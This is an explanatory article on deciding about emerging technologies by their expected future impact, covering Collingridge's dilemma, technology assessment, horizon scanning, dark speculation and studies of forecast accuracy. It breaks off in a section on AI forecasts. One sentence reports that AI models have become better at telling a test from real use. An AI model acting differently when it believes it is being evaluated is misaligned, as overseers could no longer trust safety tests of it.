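# Deciding about emerging technologies by their potential future impact: AI, robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognotechnology

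## Why would a technology's future impact count for more than its present one?

Governments and companies often have to decide whether to fund, permit or restrict a technology, or leave it alone, before it has much effect. They may be considering a grant for brain implants, a permit to release an engineered organism or a bill on artificial intelligence. The technology's present impact, meaning the good and harm that anyone can already observe, usually looks minor because few people have used it or been harmed by it. Its potential impact, meaning the good and harm it could do if it matures and spreads, weighted by how likely that is, may be many times larger.

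Scholars of innovation call such a technology "emerging", a word they long used loosely. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, compared twelve studies that had tried to define it and drew out five marks:

- radical novelty, at least in the domain where people now apply the technology;
- fast growth relative to rival technologies, in researchers, money, patents or products;
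- coherence, which means that a lasting community of experts works on it and treats it as a thing of its own;
- prominent impact, most of which "lies in the future";
- uncertainty and ambiguity, since nobody can put firm odds on the outcomes or even list them all.

Nine of the twelve studies mentioned large impact and only two mentioned radical novelty, so the usual meaning of "emerging technology" depends more on potential impact than on newness. A technology is most novel at the start, when its impact is lowest, and becomes less novel as it spreads and its effects become easier to predict.

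### The five fields

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought. The most capable models are general-purpose, so a single one can write text and code, make images and operate other software. AI's present impact is wide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, which leaves roughly 1.5 billion who do. AI's potential impact includes automating most office work.

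Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. Today, robot arms weld and paint cars, but a robot that could learn any manual job would change the working lives of billions of people.

Nanotechnology makes materials and devices with parts about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Some vaccines use fat particles of this size to carry their active ingredient. A far-off possibility is the molecular assembler, a machine that would build almost any product atom by atom but so far exists only in theory.

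Biotechnology uses or alters living things. Engineered microbes already make insulin for people with diabetes. The same skills could one day cure most inherited diseases, or let a small group create a new plague.

Cognotechnology, which most people now call neurotechnology, reads, alters or extends the working of the mind. Implanted electrodes already ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Later devices might improve healthy users' memory or expose their thoughts to an employer.

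### What the principle says about a decision

The principle is to choose the option with the best expected impact over the technology's whole course, benefits included, and to give the present footprint no more weight than its share of that total. In symbols, the value of an option *a* (a grant, a ban, a safeguard) is

V(a) = Σₜ Σₛ dᵗ · p(s | a) · [B(s, t) − H(s, t)]

Here *s* is a path the technology might take, p(s | a) is the chance of that path if the official picks option *a*, B and H are the benefits and harms in year *t* (H includes the option's cost), and *d* is a factor that discounts later years. The present footprint is the single term for *t* = 0.

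Suppose a technology yields a net benefit of 1 million a year today. It has a 10% chance of growing into something worth 1,000 million a year, a 2% chance of doing 3,000 million of harm a year, and otherwise comes to nothing. The expected benefit is 100 million a year and the expected harm is 60 million, which leaves a balance of 40 million. A ban would forgo that balance. A safeguard that costs 5 million a year and halves the chance of harm would raise it to 65 million, even though the safeguard costs five times what the technology is worth today. Judging the technology by its potential future impact therefore counts against banning it, and also against leaving it without safeguards because it looks harmless now.

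In the same example, raising the chance of harm from 2% to 4% lowers the balance without a safeguard from plus 40 to minus 20. This sensitivity is a weakness, because hardly anyone can tell 2% from 4% for an event that has never happened. The safeguard would still be worthwhile, at plus 35, so an official can sometimes pick a good option without knowing the odds well.

The probability of each outcome depends on which option an official chooses. For example, if other countries will develop the technology regardless, a national ban leaves most of the danger in place and mainly delays the benefits at home.

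The precautionary principle is a family of rules, varying widely in strength, about how much proof of harm an official needs before acting. Under those rules, lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection. The expected-impact principle is instead about which effects to count when judging a technology. It applies even to a promising vaccine method that nobody suspects of harm, where the precautionary principle offers no guidance, and it may favour permitting a technology whose harm is proven but small.

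### Why the gap can be wide

Most uses of a versatile technology are still unknown when officials first assess it. Rotolo and colleagues describe how wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. Engineers then used it to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, later to carry voices and broadcasts, and eventually to send data over Wi-Fi. An assessment of the laboratory equipment would have missed nearly all of these later uses. General-purpose AI has many uses from the outset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of models that underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it.

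Some technologies could also copy themselves. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, centred his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) on this danger. He argued that one self-copying robot or organism can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. When something grows by doubling, an early count greatly understates its later numbers. Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion, but after twenty there are only about a million. Of the technologies that worried Joy, only engineered organisms reproduce in this way today, while self-copying robots and nanomachines remain conjecture.

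As a technology becomes cheaper, more people can use it and misuse it. Joy pointed out that a nuclear weapon required rare materials and protected information, whereas he expected knowledge alone to be enough for the newer technologies. Very few organisations can build a leading AI system, because development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, others can copy the model for almost nothing and the developer cannot recall it.

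Finally, progress in one field can speed up another. The clearest examples now come from AI. Bengio and colleagues' list of general-purpose systems includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and Gemini Robotics, which controls robots. The link between fields also creates a risk that someone assessing AI and biotechnology separately would miss. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

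### From Joy to Moor

Joy's essay brought the argument about robotics, genetics and nanotechnology to a wide public. He acknowledged the "untold promise" of these fields, which for him included treatments for most diseases, but he feared that a series of small advances, each sensible by itself, would add up to great power and great danger. This is a problem for anyone who judges a technology by its present impact, because they would find each advance acceptable.

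His evidence was weaker than his argument. He relied heavily on forecasts by enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he had already changed his mind about nanotechnology twice. After 1989, physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, a colleague told him that electronics made of single molecules had become practical, and he changed his mind again. A judgement about potential impact that depends on one conversation is not a firm basis for stopping a field of research.

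Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how technology and society interact, thought the debate was more complex than a quarrel between builders and Luddites. They noted in their chapter of *The Invisible Future* that some of the strongest warnings about nuclear technology came from Einstein and Oppenheimer. Society can respond to a danger while the technology is still growing, so a forecast that leaves out this response will tend to overstate the harm.

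Two years after Joy's essay, a US report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), used the same outlook to argue for funding. Edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, it brought together nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and made bold predictions for the next two decades. Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) later examined the initiative behind the report in a project for the European Commission. In *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, they wrote that they had looked for roadmaps but found visions, and concluded that the initiative served mainly to argue for more nanotechnology money. Very little cognitive science dealt with events at the nanoscale, so the convergence was partly a hope. Some researchers paid lip service to the visions to secure grants. People who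 estimate a technology's potential often stand to gain from the estimate, and officials have to allow for that as much when they weigh promised benefits as when they weigh predicted disasters.

In 2005 the philosopher James Moor gave the idea a more general form. *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey 2012) describes his three stages. At introduction a technology is costly and has few users. During permeation its price falls and its devices become standard. In the power stage it is cheap, widespread and firmly established, and affects even people who do not use it. What Moor called "Moor's law" holds that ethical problems increase as a technological revolution's social impact grows, because more users and more kinds of use create more situations in which someone can do wrong or suffer harm. Brey adds a research and development stage before these, in which no application exists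 yet. He counts only research and introduction as "emerging", which would exclude today's AI. The definition of Rotolo and colleagues can still include it, because a technology with a large present impact may have a larger one ahead.

Moor wanted ethicists to study technologies during development and project their likely consequences. David Sanford Horner doubts that anyone can do this well, because information about the future is poor, development takes sudden turns, technologies produce effects opposite to those their makers intended, and a prediction may itself change what people do. These are good reasons to distrust detailed forecasts, but weaker reasons to disregard future impact, since an official who looks only at present impact is also making a forecast by assuming that the future will resemble the present. Some consequences also follow from the nature of a technology, whatever form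 it takes. Brey gives the example of nuclear power, whose developers knew early on that any reactor would leave radioactive waste.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

If most of a technology's impact lies ahead, there is a case for acting early, when the least is known about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but does not know which effects will need correcting. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested, workers have trained and other systems depend on the technology, so change is slow and expensive. For example, a city can choose where to put its roads before people own cars, but it can hardly start again once homes, shops and jobs lie along them. Collingridge recommended choosing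 decisions that are easy to correct.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. This account puts more emphasis on the harm of acting early than the usual account of Collingridge's dilemma does, because rules can also become hard to change. For example, some AI rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

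We also learn less about AI by waiting than Collingridge's account would suggest. He assumed that effects become visible with use, but time alone will not solve two problems with AI. Companies already hold some of the missing knowledge and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Tests before release are also a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

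However, a government can require developers to disclose what they know without first determining how dangerous the technology is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks policymakers for this kind of reporting from the developers of the most capable models. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce this kind of information, including safety evaluations and incident reports. Bengio and colleagues consider these measures too recent to know how useful they will be.

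## How can an impact that has not yet happened be estimated?

To use the expected-impact formula, an official needs a list of the paths a technology might take and each path's probability, benefits and harms. Developers disclose some of this information, but mostly about systems that already exist. For the rest, analysts collect expert opinion, write accounts of possible futures or, more recently, run experiments. Most of these methods are better for listing paths than for estimating how likely, beneficial or harmful each one is.

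### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done for the people who must decide about it. The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to do this work in 1972. Members of Congress had complained for years that they had too little technical advice of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who objected in 1963 that committees often relied for advice on the scientists who would spend the money.

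The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes how the office ran a study. A committee chairman usually requested the study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to go ahead. Staff then worked on it for one to two years, hiring outside specialists for case studies and data analysis. A panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to suggest other approaches and criticise drafts. Staff did not press the panel to agree, because they wanted a wide range of views. Outside experts reviewed the finished report before the board released it.

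The agency produced about 750 publications this way, including background papers and case studies. According to the Congressional Research Service, many readers found them balanced and authoritative. Critics found some of them biased, or uneven in how they treated ethical and social effects. They also complained that the work took too long to keep up with legislation, which is a serious problem when the technology changes within a year.

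Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the agency's opponents argued that other bodies could do the same job. One of these, now called the Government Accountability Office, published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, the year it opened a larger unit to produce them.

Several European parliaments adopted technology assessment and kept it. In France, members of parliament carry out assessments themselves, the German and British parliaments have dedicated offices, and the Netherlands and Switzerland use organisations outside parliament. European practitioners also involved the public and designers. In a consensus conference, members of the public question experts and then write a joint verdict. In "constructive" technology assessment, a Dutch approach, analysts pass their findings to designers who can still change the product. Public panels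 are good at revealing objections that specialists overlook, but they cannot determine how likely a technology is to work.

### Horizon scanning

Analysts find technologies to assess through horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments that may matter later. The EU-funded project TechEthos ran a scan in 2021 to choose technologies that needed new ethics guidelines. *Ethical and social impacts-driven horizon scanning of new and emerging technologies* (Porcari, Buceti and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team narrowed several hundred technologies to three in about ten months.

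The team gathered its candidates from forecasts that research bodies, governments, consultancies and websites had already published. It picked out about 150 technologies and grouped them into 35 families. It then judged the families against nine criteria, using desk research, interviews, workshops and a survey of 77 experts from 21 countries:

- industrial and economic impact: novelty, usefulness across sectors, and interest from investors;
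- ethical impact: the effect on moral values, and the need for new guidance;
- public impact: the effect on societal challenges such as poverty, and on people's daily lives;
- policy impact: the attention that governments already pay to the technology;
- legal impact: the changes it would force in existing law.

The team recorded its ratings on a scale from very low to very high. This work reduced the 35 families to 16. For the final selection, the team relied mainly on the need for ethical guidance, investor interest and the effect on societal challenges, but also considered its partners' expertise. It chose climate engineering, digital extended reality (such as virtual reality) and neurotechnologies.

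The project had already dropped AI, robotics, nanotechnology and genetic technologies as separate families, largely because ethics guidance for them existed. That was sensible for a project meant to write new guidance, but it means the final list can't be read as a ranking of potential impact.

The scan also had the weaknesses of its sources. Porcari and colleagues found that most of the earlier forecasts simply assumed that emerging technologies would be disruptive, and some publishers' lists changed markedly from one year to the next. The scan's nine criteria did not include feasibility, so a "high" rating described what a technology might do if it worked, without accounting for the chance that it would not.

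### Expert elicitation

Analysts can use structured expert elicitation to estimate the probability of an event with no track record. The organiser first defines the event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it had happened. An example is "a regulator approves a memory implant for healthy adults by 2040". Each expert then privately gives a best estimate and a range. In the Delphi method, the organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates over further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others. Some organisers also include questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. The result is a set of probabilities, with reasons and a measure of how far the experts disagree.

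The choice of experts matters as much as the procedure. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) would rely on engineers to explain the technology. To predict products and uses, he would add professional forecasters, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing specialists, because someone who knows how a device works may not know whether people will want it.

Expert elicitation fails when the experts share the same mistaken sources, because further rounds then increase their agreement without making their estimates more accurate. Brey raises a related objection to ETICA, a European project that pooled many published predictions about information technology in the hope that their separate biases would matter less. He thinks its researchers should first have checked how each prediction was made. The objection applies equally to a horizon scan that starts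 from other people's lists.

### Scenarios and anticipatory ethics

Scenario analysis is a way to prepare for several futures without deciding which is most likely. Analysts pick the uncertainties that matter most, such as the price of a brain implant and whether employers may read its data. They combine these into a handful of futures and write a consistent account of how each could come about. An official can then check whether a proposed rule would work in all of them. The danger is that readers find a detailed story more believable, although every added detail makes it less probable.

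Most scenario writers judge the future by today's values. Brey explains that Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding designed "techno-ethical scenarios" to avoid this. They first describe current moral beliefs and rules around a technology, then use a catalogue of arguments from past controversies to work out the likely arguments for and against it, and finally judge how society would most plausibly settle the dispute. They applied this method to medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, and projected several changes in what the Dutch would accept. Brey objects that the method predicts what people will argue about, which may differ from what ought to worry them. For example, people may miss a serious problem hidden inside a complicated device, or argue publicly because of a misunderstanding.

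In anticipatory technology ethics, analysts examine a technology at three levels. For cognotechnology, the technology level would cover what nearly all brain-reading techniques have in common, such as access to signals from inside the head. At the artefact level, analysts would study a particular kind of device, such as an implant that stores recordings. At the level of use, they would compare a hospital that treats depression with an employer who monitors attention. The distinction matters for policy because banning a whole technology to prevent one bad use also prevents the good ones.

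Analysts then compare each item with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. They have to define each value in terms they can check. Brey, for instance, defines information privacy as the right to control access to one's personal information, so the analyst checks whether users of the device would have that control. At a later stage, the analyst judges how serious each problem is, how likely it is to become important in society, and whether solving it would damage another value. Designers and policymakers can then act on the results.

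Any checklist will miss some problems. Brey's example is the proposal that advanced robots should have rights, which most checklists would not cover. He therefore also recommends searching the literature and consulting the people affected. He illustrates the method with short examples rather than a full assessment, and admits that parts of it are "still sketchy". The method produces a ranked list of moral concerns, which an official cannot directly compare with a sum of money.

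### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn stories about the future impact of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, into numerical estimates. It compares AI with medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With frontier AI, even the list of possible harms is incomplete. Analysts who work only from past events will tend to assume that nothing worse than those events can happen.

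They therefore divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. The purpose of dark speculation is to imagine more of them and then estimate their size. It has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
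3. Meanwhile, they follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for total risk.
5. It publishes the account and the figures.
6. It writes another account and repeats the process.

The expected annual loss from a catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. The agency adds this up over all the catastrophes on its list. To use invented numbers, if underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and a loss of $40 billion, the event adds $200 million a year to the total. An analyst who does not speculate systematically has a probability π of thinking of the event, and so on average leaves out (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25%, the omission is $150 million a year.

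Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers, who try to make a disaster plausible, from the underwriters, who judge its probability, so that the underwriters can call it almost impossible however frightening the story is. A detailed story also shows where somebody could have prevented the disaster. This may be the most useful result of the exercise, because it is useful even if the estimated frequency is badly wrong.

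The proposal has a precedent. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, the government sends insurers a description of an invented attack and asks what they would lose. One scenario specified a radioactive car bomb, the street corner in Atlanta where it exploded and the direction of the wind. However, insurers in that exercise mainly estimate losses, so it is only weak evidence that they could also estimate how often an unprecedented event will happen, which is harder.

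The evidence so far is only a mathematical model. The proof that an analyst who does not speculate will understate the risk compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' own total, not with actual losses. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrated strange disasters, every new story would make the total less accurate. The model does include over-anxious estimates, which are most likely to trigger an unjustified ban in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute them.

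The paper lists further limits. Its model treats disasters as independent, whereas real attacks may come in clusters after someone finds a new weakness. Publishing the stories could help attackers. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so its total could inform only the harm side of a decision. Nobody has yet run the full process, and according to the paper, trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

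### Experiments in simulated futures

Many impacts depend on how ordinary people will behave, and researchers can study some of that behavior directly. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue for doing so before a technology exists. Researchers recruit people, place them in a simulated future, change one feature at a time between groups, and record what they think and do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged setting. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss, while experimenters watched by camera and made the robot's decisions.

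Their main example is the driverless car. In studies that began in 2016, they asked people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted cars that put passengers first. This conflict matters to any estimate of impact, because a rule that the public supports could discourage people from buying the safer car. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions worldwide.

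Other researchers had people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. People cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other humans, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways such findings can mislead. Participants may misjudge how they would react to something unfamiliar. The technology may turn out differently from what participants were asked about, as happened with surveys some 20 years ago on using nanotechnology to boost mental capacities. Society may also change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, made people more willing to accept care robots.

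To limit these problems, the authors advise researchers to study technologies that have reached at least a small prototype, and effects that are moderate in size and appear soon after introduction. For AI, they would study narrow applications such as medical triage and avoid scenarios in which all of society changes. This is sound advice, but it excludes many cases where potential impact most exceeds present impact.

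The experiments show that researchers can measure reactions to a technology before anyone can buy it. The authors credit the driverless-car studies with informing policy recommendations and laws, but they do not test whether participants' choices matched what people did later. Their proposals for dedicated funding and common standards have not yet been adopted.

### A worked estimate

An analyst can combine the results of these methods by breaking a potential impact into factors. Elicitation can supply the chance that a technology matures, experiments can suggest how widely people will use it, and scenarios can show which harms to count. Consider a robot that lifts frail people at home. All the numbers here are invented:

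- The chance that the robot matures is 10%.
- If it does, households will use 10 million of them.
- Each robot brings a benefit of $1,000 a year after its running costs.
- Without safeguards, each would cause $4,000 of harm a year through falls and injuries.
- Safeguards avert 90% of that harm and miss 10%, which leaves $400.

The expected net impact is therefore

0.10 × 10 million × ($1,000 − $4,000 × 0.10) = $600 million a year.

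The table shows what happens to this figure when one factor becomes ten times smaller or larger and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Starting value | Net impact if ten times smaller ($ million a year) | Net impact if ten times larger ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of maturity | 10% | 60 | 6,000 |
| Robots in use | 10 million | 60 | 6,000 |
| Benefit per robot | $1,000 | −300 | 9,600 |
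| Harm per robot before safeguards | $4,000 | 960 | −3,000 |
| Share of harm that safeguards miss | 10% | 960 | −3,000 |

The benefit per robot has the widest range, so it affects the size of the estimate most. The chance of maturity and the number of robots also change the size a great deal, but they never turn a gain into a loss. An official who only has to permit or forbid the robot could therefore spend less time on when it will arrive and more on what each one does and how well the safeguards work. If safeguards averted 99% of the harm instead of 90%, the remaining harm would be a tenth as large.

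The priorities change when the decision itself costs money. If a research programme costs $100 million a year and the robot will not appear without it, the programme is worth $500 million at the starting values. If the chance that the robot matures is 1%, the programme loses $40 million. Deciding on the grant therefore requires a good estimate of that chance, which deciding on the permit may not.

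Errors also multiply, because the expected harm is the product of four factors: the chance that the robot matures, the number of robots, the harm per robot and the share of harm that safeguards miss. An analyst who sets each factor three times too high will overstate the harm 81-fold. The single figure of $600 million also does not show the most likely result, which is that the robot never matures and has no impact. An analyst should therefore publish the factors and their ranges along with the total.

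### What the estimates leave out

The table covers a robot that lifts people. If owners later use the robot to guard houses, or thieves use it to enter them, the table omits those effects and so counts them as zero. Dark speculation can identify some of the missing effects, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that some catastrophes will remain unimagined. Adding a general allowance for the unknown would not solve this, because unforeseen uses can be good or bad and nobody knows which will be larger.

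The estimate also leaves out how society responds to the first injuries. Manufacturers might redesign the robot, but people might also grow careless as they get used to it. Sometimes the public's reaction changes how widely a technology spreads. Rahwan and colleagues recall that public opposition to genetically modified food in the 1990s surprised companies and regulators, who had not anticipated the public's psychological concerns.

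Changes in values are the hardest to include, because they alter what counts as a benefit. The contraceptive pill gave women more control over their education and careers, and it changed attitudes to sex before marriage and to women's work. By the standards common at the time, an assessor in the 1950s might have recorded some of these changes as harms that many people today would call benefits. An analyst can calculate the result under both sets of values. If one set gives a gain and the other a loss, better forecasting will not resolve the difference, and the choice between them is political.

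## How accurate have forecasts of these technologies been?

An official deciding on a research grant needs to estimate how likely the technology is to mature, and usually relies on someone's forecast. Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts and found hit rates ranging from 14% to 76%. The rates vary partly because some fields are easier to forecast and partly because the researchers disagreed about what counts as a hit.

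### The retrospective studies

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% counted as hits, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better. The best-rated innovations included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

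Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the hundred innovations on the main list were each more than 83% likely. On that reading, they were right about half as often as they expected.

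*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts that named a year. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late.

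*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 for 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology. The forecasts, nearly all for 2020, came from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed and could give partial scores. A technology counted as existing if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally.

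This test was generous, since a forecast could score full marks even if the weapon arrived ten years early or never reached a regular army unit. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. They regard the second gap as serious, because an unexpected weapon can badly harm a country. An official weighing potential impact has the same problem, since a high score for past predictions does not show how many technologies forecasters failed to predict.

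*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the work of Fye and colleagues to population, the economy and the environment, using only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins could verify 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. The hit rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

### Field, horizon and method

Forecasts about computers have been the most accurate. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the items on computers and communication as correct, against less than half of the other items. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensing, cyber and command systems, but 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. Computers were becoming cheaper and more capable, which brought in more users, who contributed ideas and paid for further improvements.

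Other fields had no such steady trend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that anyone who in 1966 had extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only large area where they would have expected too little. The good record of computing forecasts is therefore little reason to trust a forecast about nanomaterials or brain implants.

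Studies disagree on whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply with distance, whereas Mullins found almost no change, with accuracy of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Mullins's scoring rule may hide some of the decline, because it allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts, both specialists and generalists were less accurate about more distant events. However, *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that Tetlock's study had no direct evidence on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond three to five years.

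In Mullins's sample, forecasters who extended measured trends did better than those who collected expert opinions, by 48% to 16%. Nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 document, so the gap may partly reflect that document's faults. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An analyst could therefore ask experts which technologies will work and use trends to estimate the dates.

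### Why the scoring is disputed

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of this work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he contrasts forecasts precise enough to check with others that are too vague. A 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 can be marked right or wrong. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 is harder to judge. If it meant a universal vaccine, it failed, but if it meant wide use of ordinary vaccines, it was already close to true when it was made.

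Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so a judge cannot tell how confident the forecaster was. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, a forecaster can score 90% by choosing easy questions. Fye et al. and Mullins both compared their results with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their comparisons convincing.

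Other writers object to judging forecasts by accuracy at all. Vanston argues in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them. A warning that leads to an effective safeguard would then count as a failed forecast. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also treats accuracy as desirable but not essential. The objection is fair, but anyone whose prediction has failed can make it. Forecasters could address this by stating beforehand what they expect with and without the safeguard.

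Forecasters can publish predictions with dates and later check them against what happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this on 1 January 2018, with predictions about AI, space travel and driverless cars, which companies had promised too early. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), Brooks left the original wording unchanged and committed to scoring the predictions every year until 2050.

### Scoring the 2002 report

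The 2002 US report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* listed about twenty advances across all five fields that the right investments could bring within roughly two decades. The table paraphrases six of them and marks each twice, once for the technology and once for the effect on people's lives. Part marks are possible, as in Kott and Perconti's study. A mark of 1 means that the prediction came true, 0.5 that it partly did and 0 that it did not.

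| Field | Prediction for about 2022 | Position in 2026 | Technology | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and computing | People anywhere will get the information they need at once, in a form that suits them | Phones and AI assistants do this, but about a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robotics and AI | Robots and software agents will be far more useful because they will fit human goals and personality | Software agents write code and do office work, while most robots still repeat set tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
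| Nanotechnology | Homes, aircraft and machines of all kinds will use materials with exactly the desired properties, some of which adapt to changing conditions | Composites make up about half the weight of some airliners, but adaptive materials are rare and most homes use conventional ones | 0.5 | 0 |
| Biotechnology | Control over the genes of people, animals and crops will greatly benefit welfare, and wide ethical agreement will follow | Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by gene editing, but countries still disagree about engineered crops and embryos | 1 | 0.5 |
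| Cognotechnology | Fast links between brains and machines will transform factory work and control cars | Implants let a small number of paralysed people type or speak through a computer, and factories do not use them | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wearable sensors | Comfortable devices will make everyone more aware of their health and of pollution around them | Watches detect irregular heartbeats and skin patches track blood sugar, but few people wear pollution sensors | 1 | 0.5 |

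The average mark is 0.75 for the technologies and 0.33 for their effects. These marks are debatable, since a judge who cared mainly about software agents would give the robotics row full marks, and one who took "everyone" literally would give the wearables row none for effect. Six predictions are also too few to measure a hit rate. But the technology mark is at least as high as the effect mark in every row, so the gap between the averages does not depend on one generous decision.

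The time limit matters less, because brain implants are unlikely to transform factories even by 2028, the deadline for a 20-year forecast from 2002 under the rule that Fye and colleagues used. The report's largest promise has until 2052. It suggested that within half a century intelligent machines might create enough wealth to feed, clothe and house the whole world. That is more time than enthusiasts originally allowed for molecular assemblers.

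### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters and of nearer-term events. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war or climate, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers ran it in four stages over four months, and rewarded both accuracy and reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

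Specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about one-eighth as high.

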